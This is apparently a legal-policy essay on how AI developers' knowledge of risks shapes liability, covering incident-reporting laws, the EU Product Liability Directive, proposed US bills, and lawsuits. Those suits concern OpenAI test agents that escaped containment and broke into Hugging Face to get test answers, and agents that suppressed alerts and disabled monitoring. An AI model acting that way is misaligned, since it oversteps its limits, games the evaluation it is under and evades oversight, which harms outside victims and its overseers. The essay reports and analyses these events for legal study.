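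Few of the incidents so far would clearly have to be reported under California's SB 53. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that three of the law's four categories of incident apply only after physical harm or a catastrophe. If somebody steals a model or its developer loses control of it, the developer has to report this only if it causes death or injury. The threshold for a catastrophe is 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception. A developer could therefore see its agent steal passwords in repeated tests without having to report an incident.

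According to LawAI, a developer reporting a qualifying incident need only state when it happened, why the law covers it, and whether the company was using the model internally, and add a "short and plain" account of events. The public receives only an annual summary that combines all the reports, so the photographer's lawyer would probably have to demand the developer's copy during the lawsuit. An executive order has since asked California officials to recommend a broader definition of a qualifying incident that would cover cases like the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

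New York's law will require a company to report a critical incident if it reasonably believes one has occurred, whereas California requires a report only when one definitely has, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). New York's rule produces useful evidence of notice, because a company must record a well-founded suspicion before it has finished investigating. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but victims cannot sue under the Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. In California, too, only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

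A victim might still cite a breach of either law in a negligence claim. In California, a court can presume that a company that broke a statute was careless, but only if the breach caused the injury and the injury is the kind the statute was meant to prevent. Suppose the developer conceals a reportable incident in March and its agent deletes the photographer's archive in June. The photographer would have to show that a report in March would have led somebody to stop the agent, which would be hard when the reports stay confidential. The developer's knowledge of the incident would help the photographer's claim far more than its failure to report it.

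The federal government may also challenge these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 presidential order that directs federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

#### The European Union

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must track and report serious incidents. The Act defines these to include deaths, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI points out that lawmakers wrote this definition for finished AI systems, not the models inside them, and that "property" here seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, the definition would not cover most hacking.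 The European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind companies or courts, add serious cybersecurity breaches.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded a public registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain the difference. It's also unclear how far the reporting duty extends to models that a company uses only internally.

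The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This protects a company from an inference of fault, but the report still shows that the company knew. If a developer reported a break-in by its agent in March and the same agent entered someone's account in June, that person could use the report much as the photographer would use the supplier's letter.

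### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

A different European law will soon give some victims a claim that doesn't depend on what the developer knew. Directive 2024/2853 covers products that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left the status of software unclear. The new directive expressly treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity.

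The victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. A court considers, among other things, how people can be expected to use the product, whether it can learn or acquire new features after release, and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements. People are surely entitled to expect that an accounting firm's agent won't log in to their accounts.

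The photographer would still recover nothing under the directive. It compensates individuals for death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but excludes data used for professional purposes. A neighbour who lost family pictures in the same incident could claim. The photographer, and a company such as Hugging Face, would have to rely on national law, which usually means proving fault. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but abandoned it in 2025.

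#### What anyone could have known

A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is objective: it depends on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what the company knew. A developer that never tested its agent for password misuse therefore cannot use this defence if a competent tester could have found the problem. Now that Anthropic and AISI have published their methods, few developers could plausibly claim that nobody knew how to look for break-ins. The defence might still work for misconduct that no existing test could have revealed. Member states may exclude the defence for some products.

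Even after a product goes on sale, its manufacturer must take account of what becomes discoverable for as long as the product remains under its control. Control includes being able to supply updates, which matters a good deal for an AI agent that runs on its developer's servers. Under the 1985 directive, the only relevant time was when the manufacturer put the product into circulation.

#### Updates and test records

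Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product. They lose that defence if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, while the product is still under their control. Suppose a developer releases an agent in January 2027, and in March criminals find a way to make it hand over its users' passwords. If the developer can fix this from its own servers but doesn't, it can't defend itself by proving that the agent was safe in January, whether or not it had heard about the criminals.

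The rules on evidence could matter even more. Many European courts give claimants little access to the other side's documents. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant material. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. An obvious request would be the developer's evaluation results, which would help to prove the defect. They might also show what the company knew, but the claimant would need to prove that knowledge only in a separate claim based on fault.

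### Bills that would make liability depend on knowledge

American hacking law is poorly suited to AI agents because it depends on intent. According to Independent Tribune, no court has decided how to establish intent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, when a program rather than a person caused the intrusion. In August 2026 an appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under the Act over Perplexity's shopping agents, but those agents were acting for human users.

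At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said of companies whose agents cause damage, "If you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The AI Agent Accountability Act, which he announced the next day with the Democrat Chris Murphy, stops short of the strict liability his remark suggests, because it makes liability depend on knowledge. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes separate tests for operators and developers, who could both face civil and criminal liability. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer without reasonable safeguards in place would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.

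The developer's test depends on what an agent can do rather than what it tends to do. Leading developers would almost always have notice, because they all now measure their models' hacking skills and many advertise them. The test resembles *Mirvahedy*, in which the owners' general knowledge that horses bolt was enough. A dispute under the bill would mostly be about whether the safeguards were reasonable, much as in an ordinary negligence case. The operator's test is narrower, since an accounting firm that never read its log would not have known what the agent would do.

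Hawley has little support from his own party. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that other Republicans on the panel mostly stressed competition with China. The day before the hearing, AI executives signed a safety commitment at the White House. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it would not help a victim in court.

The older AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Each of these federal bills will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current term ends.

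The same deadline applies to the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced in June 2025. It would protect developers from lawsuits over errors that their AI makes while doctors, lawyers or other professionals are using it for clients. In return, the developer would have to publish details of the model and its design, and tell those professionals about its known failures and limits. The developer would have 30 days to update this information after discovering an important new failure. It would have no protection if it had been reckless. A developer that found a problem would therefore be better off publishing it than keeping quiet. The bill would not apply in the photographer's case because, even if accountants count as professionals, the photographer wasn't their client.

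State safe-harbour bills offer similar bargains. Illinois's SB 3444, from 2026, would shield developers from liability for catastrophic harms if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that knew of the danger could lose this protection, since recklessness generally means going ahead despite a known danger. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers certified by an approved private body a defence against injury claims.

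Other states are considering bills under which the developer's knowledge would hardly matter. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, and Andrew Macurdy, a New Jersey assemblyman, describe bills in New York and Rhode Island in an article carried by LawAI. Under these bills, a developer would be liable, however careful it had been, if its AI system did something that would be a crime or a civil wrong for a human and no user or intermediary was at fault. Macurdy's bill, A5090, would let New Jersey's attorney general seek penalties and damages when an AI system engages in criminal conduct.

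### Where notice changes what a developer owes

Suppose two developers sell identical agents. One has test results showing that its agent uses passwords it comes across, and the other never ran the test. Neither has restricted its agent, and each agent causes the same loss.

| Rule | The developer knew | The developer never tested |
|---|---|---|
| American negligence | Liable if a reasonable developer would have restricted the agent | Liable only if a reasonable developer would also have run the test |
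| AB 316 | Cannot blame the agent | Cannot blame the agent |
| Reporting laws | Must report a qualifying incident, which then proves notice | Has no test result to report |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Liable if the agent is defective | Liable if the agent is defective |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (proposed) | Liable if its safeguards against hacking are unreasonable | The same, if it should have known the agent could hack |
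| RISE Act (proposed) | Immune if it disclosed the problem, but not if it hid it | Immune if it disclosed what it did know and was not reckless |

Among the laws already in force, only negligence makes the first developer more likely to owe compensation because of what it knew. That difference disappears if the jury decides that the second developer should have run the test. The reporting laws and the directive's disclosure rules mainly help a victim prove what a developer knew. Once an American developer is liable for negligence, better proof of its knowledge doesn't raise the photographer's compensation above $40,000, though it could expose the developer to punitive damages.

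## Lawsuits over what AI developers knew

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took confidential information from its servers. OpenAI has acknowledged the breach, so the lawsuits that followed are mainly about what it knew beforehand. Hugging Face has not sued, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, had no plans to, according to Independent Tribune. The three main suits come from a legal nonprofit, a group of four advocacy organisations, and the state of California.

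### What OpenAI saw before the breach

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model that lacked some of the safeguards its public models have. The agents were supposed to stay in a sealed environment, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face to get the test answers. OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July. On 26 August it published a technical report, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, released the results of their own investigation.

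Both reports contained evidence that OpenAI had missed chances to stop the agents. One of its teams noticed an agent taking part in the unauthorised activity in late May, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). OpenAI acknowledges in its own report that it saw models escaping at that time and let the evaluation run, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

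Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises more dates from the nonprofit's complaint, which relies heavily on those two reports. Agents had reached the internet by 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack. On 5 July OpenAI took offline an internal system that agents had compromised, and on 7 July it resumed the evaluations. The attack on Hugging Face took place on 10 and 11 July. OpenAI maintains that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

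### The nonprofit's suit against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. It accuses the company of breaking California's computer-crime statute, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" gets into a computer or causes someone else to. The statute lets the computer's owner sue, but LASST doesn't own Hugging Face's computers. It therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices and so lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another statute.

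A private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property. LASST's staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the breach instead of doing their other work, which may count as such a loss. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the Supreme Court of California allowed a doctors' association to sue over staff time it had diverted to counter an insurer's policy. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count.

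LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and, separately, that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding a fact that one strongly suspects. As evidence about the agents, LASST cites written reasoning in which some of them called their own conduct "out of scope and unethical". A court probably wouldn't treat this as OpenAI's knowledge, because software isn't an employee. AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but LASST must still show that a person at the company knew or deliberately avoided knowing.

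The events of early July are better evidence. If OpenAI shut the system down because agents had taken it over, it restarted the tests knowing that these agents could escape. It was also able to stop them, since it had just done so. A Roman master who knew of his slave's wrong and could have prevented it lost the right to surrender the slave. But OpenAI could reply that it thought it had fixed the problem, or that nobody there knew the agents would target Hugging Face. The Roman rule concerned knowledge of a particular act, and on OpenAI's account it didn't know about this one until it was over.

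LASST is seeking its legal fees and an injunction, but not damages. The injunction is a court order that would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorization, whether directly or through agents. Because the proposed order includes the word "knowingly", LASST might have to prove OpenAI's knowledge again after another break-in before a judge would punish the company for violating the order. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

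### The suit against five developers

A complaint dated 12 November extends the accusation to Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, and LASST's founder is one of their lawyers. They too rely on the Unfair Competition Law and ask only for an injunction. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies know that their systems don't consistently do what the developers intend and that no reliable method exists to control them.

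Much of the evidence consists of the companies' own statements. In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that the future of AI goes very badly at about 25 percent. Such remarks are poor evidence of notice, because someone who believes that AI might destroy civilisation has no particular reason to check, for example, whether a test environment is connected to the internet.

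The complaint's examples of misconduct are more specific. They include an agent that got into an Australian government health database and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Agents also tried to hack a university library in New Mexico and got past a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. OpenAI's or Anthropic's agents were responsible for all four. Those incidents don't show what the other three defendants knew about their own models, although Meta would have more trouble making that point in its defense after its model's break-in.

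#### Anthropic's warning to investors

The four organisations also cite the registration statement that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In an amended version dated 10 November, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic had also warned that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question.

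American securities law requires companies to tell investors about significant risks, so Anthropic had little choice but to include this warning. A victim's lawyer may quote it as an admission, although it describes what could happen rather than a tendency Anthropic had found in a particular model. A more specific disclosure would be better evidence, and investors can sometimes force a company to make one. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim against Google's parent company, Alphabet, for leaving its published warnings about privacy risks unchanged after discovering a serious flaw. A developer could face a similar claim if it tells investors that its agents might break into other companies' systems when it knows they already have.

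### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the breach in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. His lawyers argue in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test "models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

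The state's evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger includes the warning signs before the breach and the company's long record of public warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. The complaint also says OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The value of that figure as proof of notice depends on when the incidents happened and when OpenAI discovered them. If 60 of them happened before 10 July, OpenAI had ample warning that its agents escaped. If the company discovered nearly all of them in the searches it ran afterwards, they show only how much it had missed. Missing dates were one reason Judge Bloom excluded evidence of most of the other crashes in the Tesla case.

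*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This disclosure can't prove what the company knew in July, but it is useful for seeking an injunction because a judge deciding whether to grant one is concerned with what may happen next.

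#### How much depends on knowledge

California has two legal claims, and knowledge matters differently in each. One is public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with a community's health, safety or comfort. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against three companies because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while actually knowing that it was dangerous. The companies had to pay to remove the hazard rather than pay damages, and they eventually settled for $305 million. If the court applies the same standard to OpenAI, a log that no one had read would not be enough to show actual knowledge. OpenAI may also object that it was testing its agents, not promoting them to the public.

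The other claim is unfair competition, partly because OpenAI allegedly misled people about its safeguards. California can win this claim without proving that OpenAI knew its statements were false, because the law prohibits statements that are likely to deceive even if the speaker believed them. Civil penalties can reach $2,500 per violation. Eighty violations would cost OpenAI at most $200,000, but the total could be far larger if a court counted each person who saw a misleading statement as a separate violation. California also wants the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

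OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. California disputes that the effort was transparent, complaining that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

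All three suits are too recent to have gone to trial. The table compares OpenAI's position with the accusations in the LASST and California suits.

| | OpenAI's position | Accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Who carried out the attack | Its agents, without instructions to do so | OpenAI, through its agents |
| Warning signs | It saw models escaping in late May and let the test run | It knew that hundreds of agents were out of control |
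| Knowledge of the attack | It heard from Hugging Face, days later | Its employees or officers knew, or chose not to find out |
| Prevention | Earlier signals could have prevented the breach | The breach was entirely foreseeable |

LASST made the accusation about hundreds of agents, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The accusation goes much further than OpenAI's admission, because an employee who sees one agent misbehave doesn't necessarily know that hundreds are doing so.

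### How a suit without damages can still give notice

LASST and the four organisations aren't seeking compensation, but their suits could affect how much developers owe later victims. If a judge grants LASST's injunction and another OpenAI agent breaks into a company, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it had no warning. OpenAI could also be in contempt of court if it knew about the order and could have complied but deliberately did not. The order wouldn't bind Google or Meta, but their lawyers would certainly read it, and a victim of one of their agents could then argue that any careful developer would have checked its own test environments.

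A complaint can give a developer some notice of a danger even if the plaintiff loses. The November complaint against five defendants is dated and describes agents attacking outside systems. If one of those defendants' agents deleted the photographer's archive in January 2027, the photographer's lawyer could use the complaint to show that the developer had heard of such behavior. But the complaint would be weaker evidence than the supplier's letter, because it doesn't mention that agent or its use of stray passwords.

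A complaint is also only an accusation. If filing one always gave notice, anyone could raise a developer's liability by paying a court fee. Patent law has a similar problem, since a company that knowingly infringes a patent may owe extra damages, and American judges have disagreed about whether a patent owner can create that knowledge just by suing. The ancient rules were stricter about who could give a warning. California's complaint resembles the Babylonian district's warning because it comes from a public authority that has investigated, but the rabbis would also have required a court to hear the evidence, and no court has done so.

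A well-documented complaint should probably count for about as much as another company's published test results. It gives a developer reason to investigate but doesn't prove its allegations.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

The chatbot suits are older than the suits over escaped agents, and some of them contain more direct allegations about testing. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods. They also accuse the company of compressing months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week so that it could launch the model before a Google product. They seek damages and an injunction.

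OpenAI answered in November 2025 that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental-health testing before its release. It also blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT and pointed out that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI has a good argument that it lacked notice if the testing was thorough and found nothing. But if the company cut the testing short, the clean result proves little, and a jury could ask what a few more weeks of testing would have revealed.

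On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A model might therefore pass a thorough test of isolated questions about suicide and still fail someone who had been talking to it for months. OpenAI acknowledged this after Adam's death, so the Raines would need to show that the company knew it earlier or should have known it.

They also allege that OpenAI had notice that Adam himself was at risk. According to their complaint, the company's automated systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. Tesla had similarly recorded McGee failing to pay attention 23 times, though he was careless rather than vulnerable. It may be that nobody at OpenAI saw the flags, but the company built the system to detect this danger, so ignoring its results is harder to excuse than missing one line in millions of transcripts.

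Seven other suits, filed in November 2025, allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Such a warning would help a plaintiff more than proof of rushed testing, since it would show that someone had identified the propensity before the release. British Columbia's suit over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge alleges that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting by telling the police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. The known danger in that suit was a person rather than the AI, as it was for the parents who failed to warn their babysitter.

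#### State suits, rulings and settlements

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, and in late September asked for a temporary order to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that these states mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite whistleblowers as evidence that OpenAI should have known that they were harmful. They also mention the Hugging Face breach, and Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

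Private suits have multiplied too. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, had helped file a dozen against OpenAI in California before it added four more in October. California's courts have combined many of these suits into one coordinated proceeding, so a single judge may decide questions about what OpenAI knew that matter in all of those cases.

The most useful ruling so far came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Google and the chatbot company Character.AI, which she filed after the death of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that Google's internal research had found the underlying technology too dangerous to release. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including one that depended on Google's knowledge. At that stage the judge had to assume that her allegations were true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so a jury never decided whether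 Google knew of the danger.

### What a plaintiff would still have to prove

If Hugging Face changed its mind and sued OpenAI for negligence, it would have to prove that OpenAI knew, or should have known, of this kind of danger. It would matter how broadly the court described that danger, as it did in the cases about horses. OpenAI knew in late May that agents had escaped a test. It could argue that an escape is different from an attack on another company, just as a horse that gets out of its field doesn't necessarily kick people. That argument is weak for agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking with some of their safeguards removed. The test required them to break into things, so an escape made an attack on someone outside considerably easier to foresee.

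Next, Hugging Face would have to identify a precaution that OpenAI should have taken. Pausing the tests until the environment was secure would be a much better candidate than leaving all the safeguards on, since the safeguards could prevent the company from measuring what the model could do. OpenAI had already paused the tests for two days in July, and a longer pause would have delayed a research project but harmed nobody outside the company.

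Pusateri's remark about every major lab suggests that OpenAI could defend itself by arguing that it was no more careless than its competitors. American courts treat industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners liable after two barges sank in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and the court didn't excuse the owners merely because most other tugs lacked them too. The defence could also backfire, because OpenAI would have known about a challenge that every lab had recognised before July.

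The last requirement is causation, so Hugging Face would need to show that a pause would probably have prevented the attack. OpenAI's acknowledgement that earlier signals could have prevented it helps, but "could have" is weaker than "probably would have". The Raines face a harder dispute, because OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Nobody denies that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI could argue that weaknesses in Hugging Face's own security made the break-in possible. AB 316 allows that argument, and a jury that accepted it would reduce the damages by Hugging Face's share of the fault.

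## Why a notice rule can reward ignorance

Much of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own report on the Hugging Face breach, and anyone who sued Anthropic over a break-in would start with tests that Anthropic ran and published. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a developer should test less. If owners owe more once they know of a danger, a test that reveals the danger also increases their liability, and the cheapest option may be not to test. American landlords have that choice with lead paint, because federal law requires them to tell new tenants about any they know of in an older home but doesn't require them to test for it.

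Ramakrishnan thinks tort law already discourages AI developers from investigating risks. Even without the threat of lawsuits, some companies would avoid testing because bad results hurt their reputation. Lawsuits give them another reason, since a record of failed tests can help a victim prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk, which opens the way to punitive damages. Regulators can demand information from carmakers and chemical companies, but AI developers have faced much less regulation of this kind. Ramakrishnan assumes that developers are no more selfless than other manufacturers, not that they care only about money. The problem worries him more in AI than elsewhere because society relies so heavily on developers to discover what their models might do.

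Testing can also help a defendant. OpenAI answered the Raines' suit by pointing to its tests of GPT-4o. In the cases Ramakrishnan found, developers defended dangerously misaligned models by arguing that they had taken reasonable precautions, which is hard to do without tests. None argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented what the model did. Negligence law therefore gives a developer some reason to test, as well as reasons not to. A pure scienter rule removes the reason to test, because an owner who doesn't know of the danger owes nothing.

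### A developer deciding whether to test

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new AI agent has a dangerous propensity, which will cause harm of 100 unless someone repairs it. A test that always finds the propensity costs 1, and a repair that completely removes it costs 10.

A developer that tests the agent, and repairs it if necessary, spends 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 on average. Without a test, the expected harm is 0.2 × 100 = 20, so testing is worthwhile for the developer and its victims combined. But if an ignorant developer owes nothing, it saves 3 by not testing, and its victims lose 20 on average.

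Now suppose an ignorant developer must pay a share *s* of the harm. Not testing costs it 20*s*, so it tests if 20*s* is more than 3, that is, if *s* is above 15 percent. The rabbis' half damages for a tam would easily be enough, as long as the ox was worth enough to cover them. The Roman cap might not be enough, since the accounting firm's agent is worth only 7.5 percent of the photographer's loss.

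When a danger is less likely, an ignorant developer must be liable for a larger share of the harm to have a reason to test. If only 2 percent of agents had the propensity, testing would cost 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.2 on average and prevent expected harm of 2, so it would still be worthwhile. But the developer would test only if it had to pay more than 60 percent of the harm when ignorant. A low baseline liability is therefore most damaging for unlikely dangers, which a developer is also least likely to discover by accident.

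Repairs to AI models are seldom complete, as the later versions of Mythos 5 showed. Suppose that, in the earlier example with the 20 percent chance, the repair leaves harm of 10 and an ignorant developer pays half of whatever harm it causes. Not testing then costs 10. Testing costs 1 + 0.2 × (10 + 10) = 5 if the developer pays for the remaining harm once. If the law makes anyone who knew of the propensity pay five times the remaining harm, testing costs 1 + 0.2 × (10 + 50) = 13, so not testing is cheaper.

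| What the developer does | Cost if those who know pay once | Cost if those who know pay five times over |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | 10 | 10 |
| Tests and repairs | 5 | 13 |
| Tests and doesn't repair | 21 | 101 |

Here the fivefold rule raises the expected harm from 2 to 20, although it was meant to punish developers that ignore a known danger. A better rule would apply the multiple only when a developer knew of a danger and didn't repair it. Testing and repairing would again cost 5, and ignoring a bad result would still cost 101. Baseline liability also must not be too low.

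A penalty may be necessary when some victims don't sue. Ignoring the result costs more than repairing the agent even in the middle column, but that assumes every victim sues. If only one in ten does, a developer that has already found the propensity expects to pay 10 in damages if it leaves the agent alone, and 11 for the repair and the remaining claims if it fixes it. Multiplying damages by five for developers that don't repair raises the 10 to 50, which makes repair much cheaper.

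Courts would have difficulty telling the two kinds of developer apart. Waymo updated its software after the school district's complaints, but its taxis kept passing buses. Jurors might disagree about whether the company took care or failed to act. If developers expect jurors to treat every incomplete repair as a failure to act, they face the incentives in the right-hand column.

### Which rules encourage learning

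The standard economic analysis, Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), considers someone who can pay a fixed sum to find out whether an activity is dangerous. According to the summary in *Learning by Negligence* (Goeschl and Pfrommer, 2015), Shavell found that strict liability gives the right incentive both to learn and to take care. A negligence rule can do the same if it makes people liable for failing to learn what they should have learned, or if it requires the care that would have been right had they learned it. A rule that judges people's care by what they actually knew does not give the right incentives.

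If the complete repair cost 30 instead of 10, repairing an untested agent would cost more than the expected harm of 20, so by the *Carroll Towing* formula a developer that knew nothing would be right to leave it alone. Testing first and repairing only if the agent proved dangerous would cost 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 7 on average, but the developer could avoid even that by staying ignorant. When the repair costs 10, a careful developer would repair the agent on suspicion alone, so it has a reason to run a cheap test that might show the repair is unnecessary. An actual-knowledge standard therefore does the most damage when precautions are too expensive to take without evidence. Retraining a model or keeping it off the market is probably that expensive.

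Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, studied companies that can't pay for all the harm they might cause. They found that a schedule of damages based only on the evidence a company had gathered by the time the harm occurred can achieve the same results as any more complicated liability scheme. A court using such a schedule would not need to know what the company had privately suspected before it ran its tests.

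Requiring companies to publish what they learn about product risks can discourage them from investigating. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found that companies investigate more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad results. This holds under negligence and when companies aren't liable at all, but under strict liability the disclosure rule makes no difference. Mandatory disclosure still helps consumers by giving them whatever the companies know, so the better rule depends on how much investigation mandatory disclosure prevents.

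Fines can have a similar effect. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company and a regulator that can fine it only with proof of harm. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows products whose risks nobody knows, so a company that investigates and finds harm is fined for a product it could have sold without a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such products. The company could escape the ban by revealing exactly how harmful its product is, but the maximum fine would then take all its profit. The company doesn't investigate in either case, unless the law makes the regulator somewhat more cautious or less punitive than would otherwise be ideal. The model is about products that companies can't easily modify, such as asbestos. An AI developer that can retrain its system has more to gain from finding harm.

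### Evidence from chemicals, patents and tobacco

In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) argued that American chemical companies had responded to these incentives. Someone who sues after developing cancer from exposure to a chemical must produce scientific evidence that the chemical can cause it. Usually only the manufacturer can pay for the research, so a company that does none has what Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance". A company that does investigate may provide the evidence against itself. Some states excuse manufacturers that did state-of-the-art research, but a company can't be sure which state's law will apply or whether a jury will think its research was good enough.

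Wagner reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce. A 1984 National Research Council study found that at least a partial hazard assessment was possible for 94 percent of pesticides and 92 percent of drugs, which the law required companies to test, but for only about 10 percent of unregulated chemicals. The prospect of lawsuits evidently didn't make companies test. It's harder to say that lawsuits stopped them from testing, because a company with no legal duty to test might simply have wanted to save the money.

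The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) still found basic safety information missing for most of the important chemicals on the American market. In 1998, chemical companies began a voluntary programme with the Environmental Protection Agency, and eventually agreed to supply basic data on more than 2,000 widely used chemicals. Liability law hadn't changed, so bad publicity and the threat of regulation can apparently outweigh the fear of lawsuits.

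Wagner's argument applies to only some AI harms. She points out that ignorance protects a manufacturer much less when the injury is immediate and easy to trace. The photographer doesn't need a scientific study to prove that an agent can delete an archive. But a family that blames a chatbot for a suicide may well need evidence about how such conversations affect people, and the developer is in the best position to collect it.

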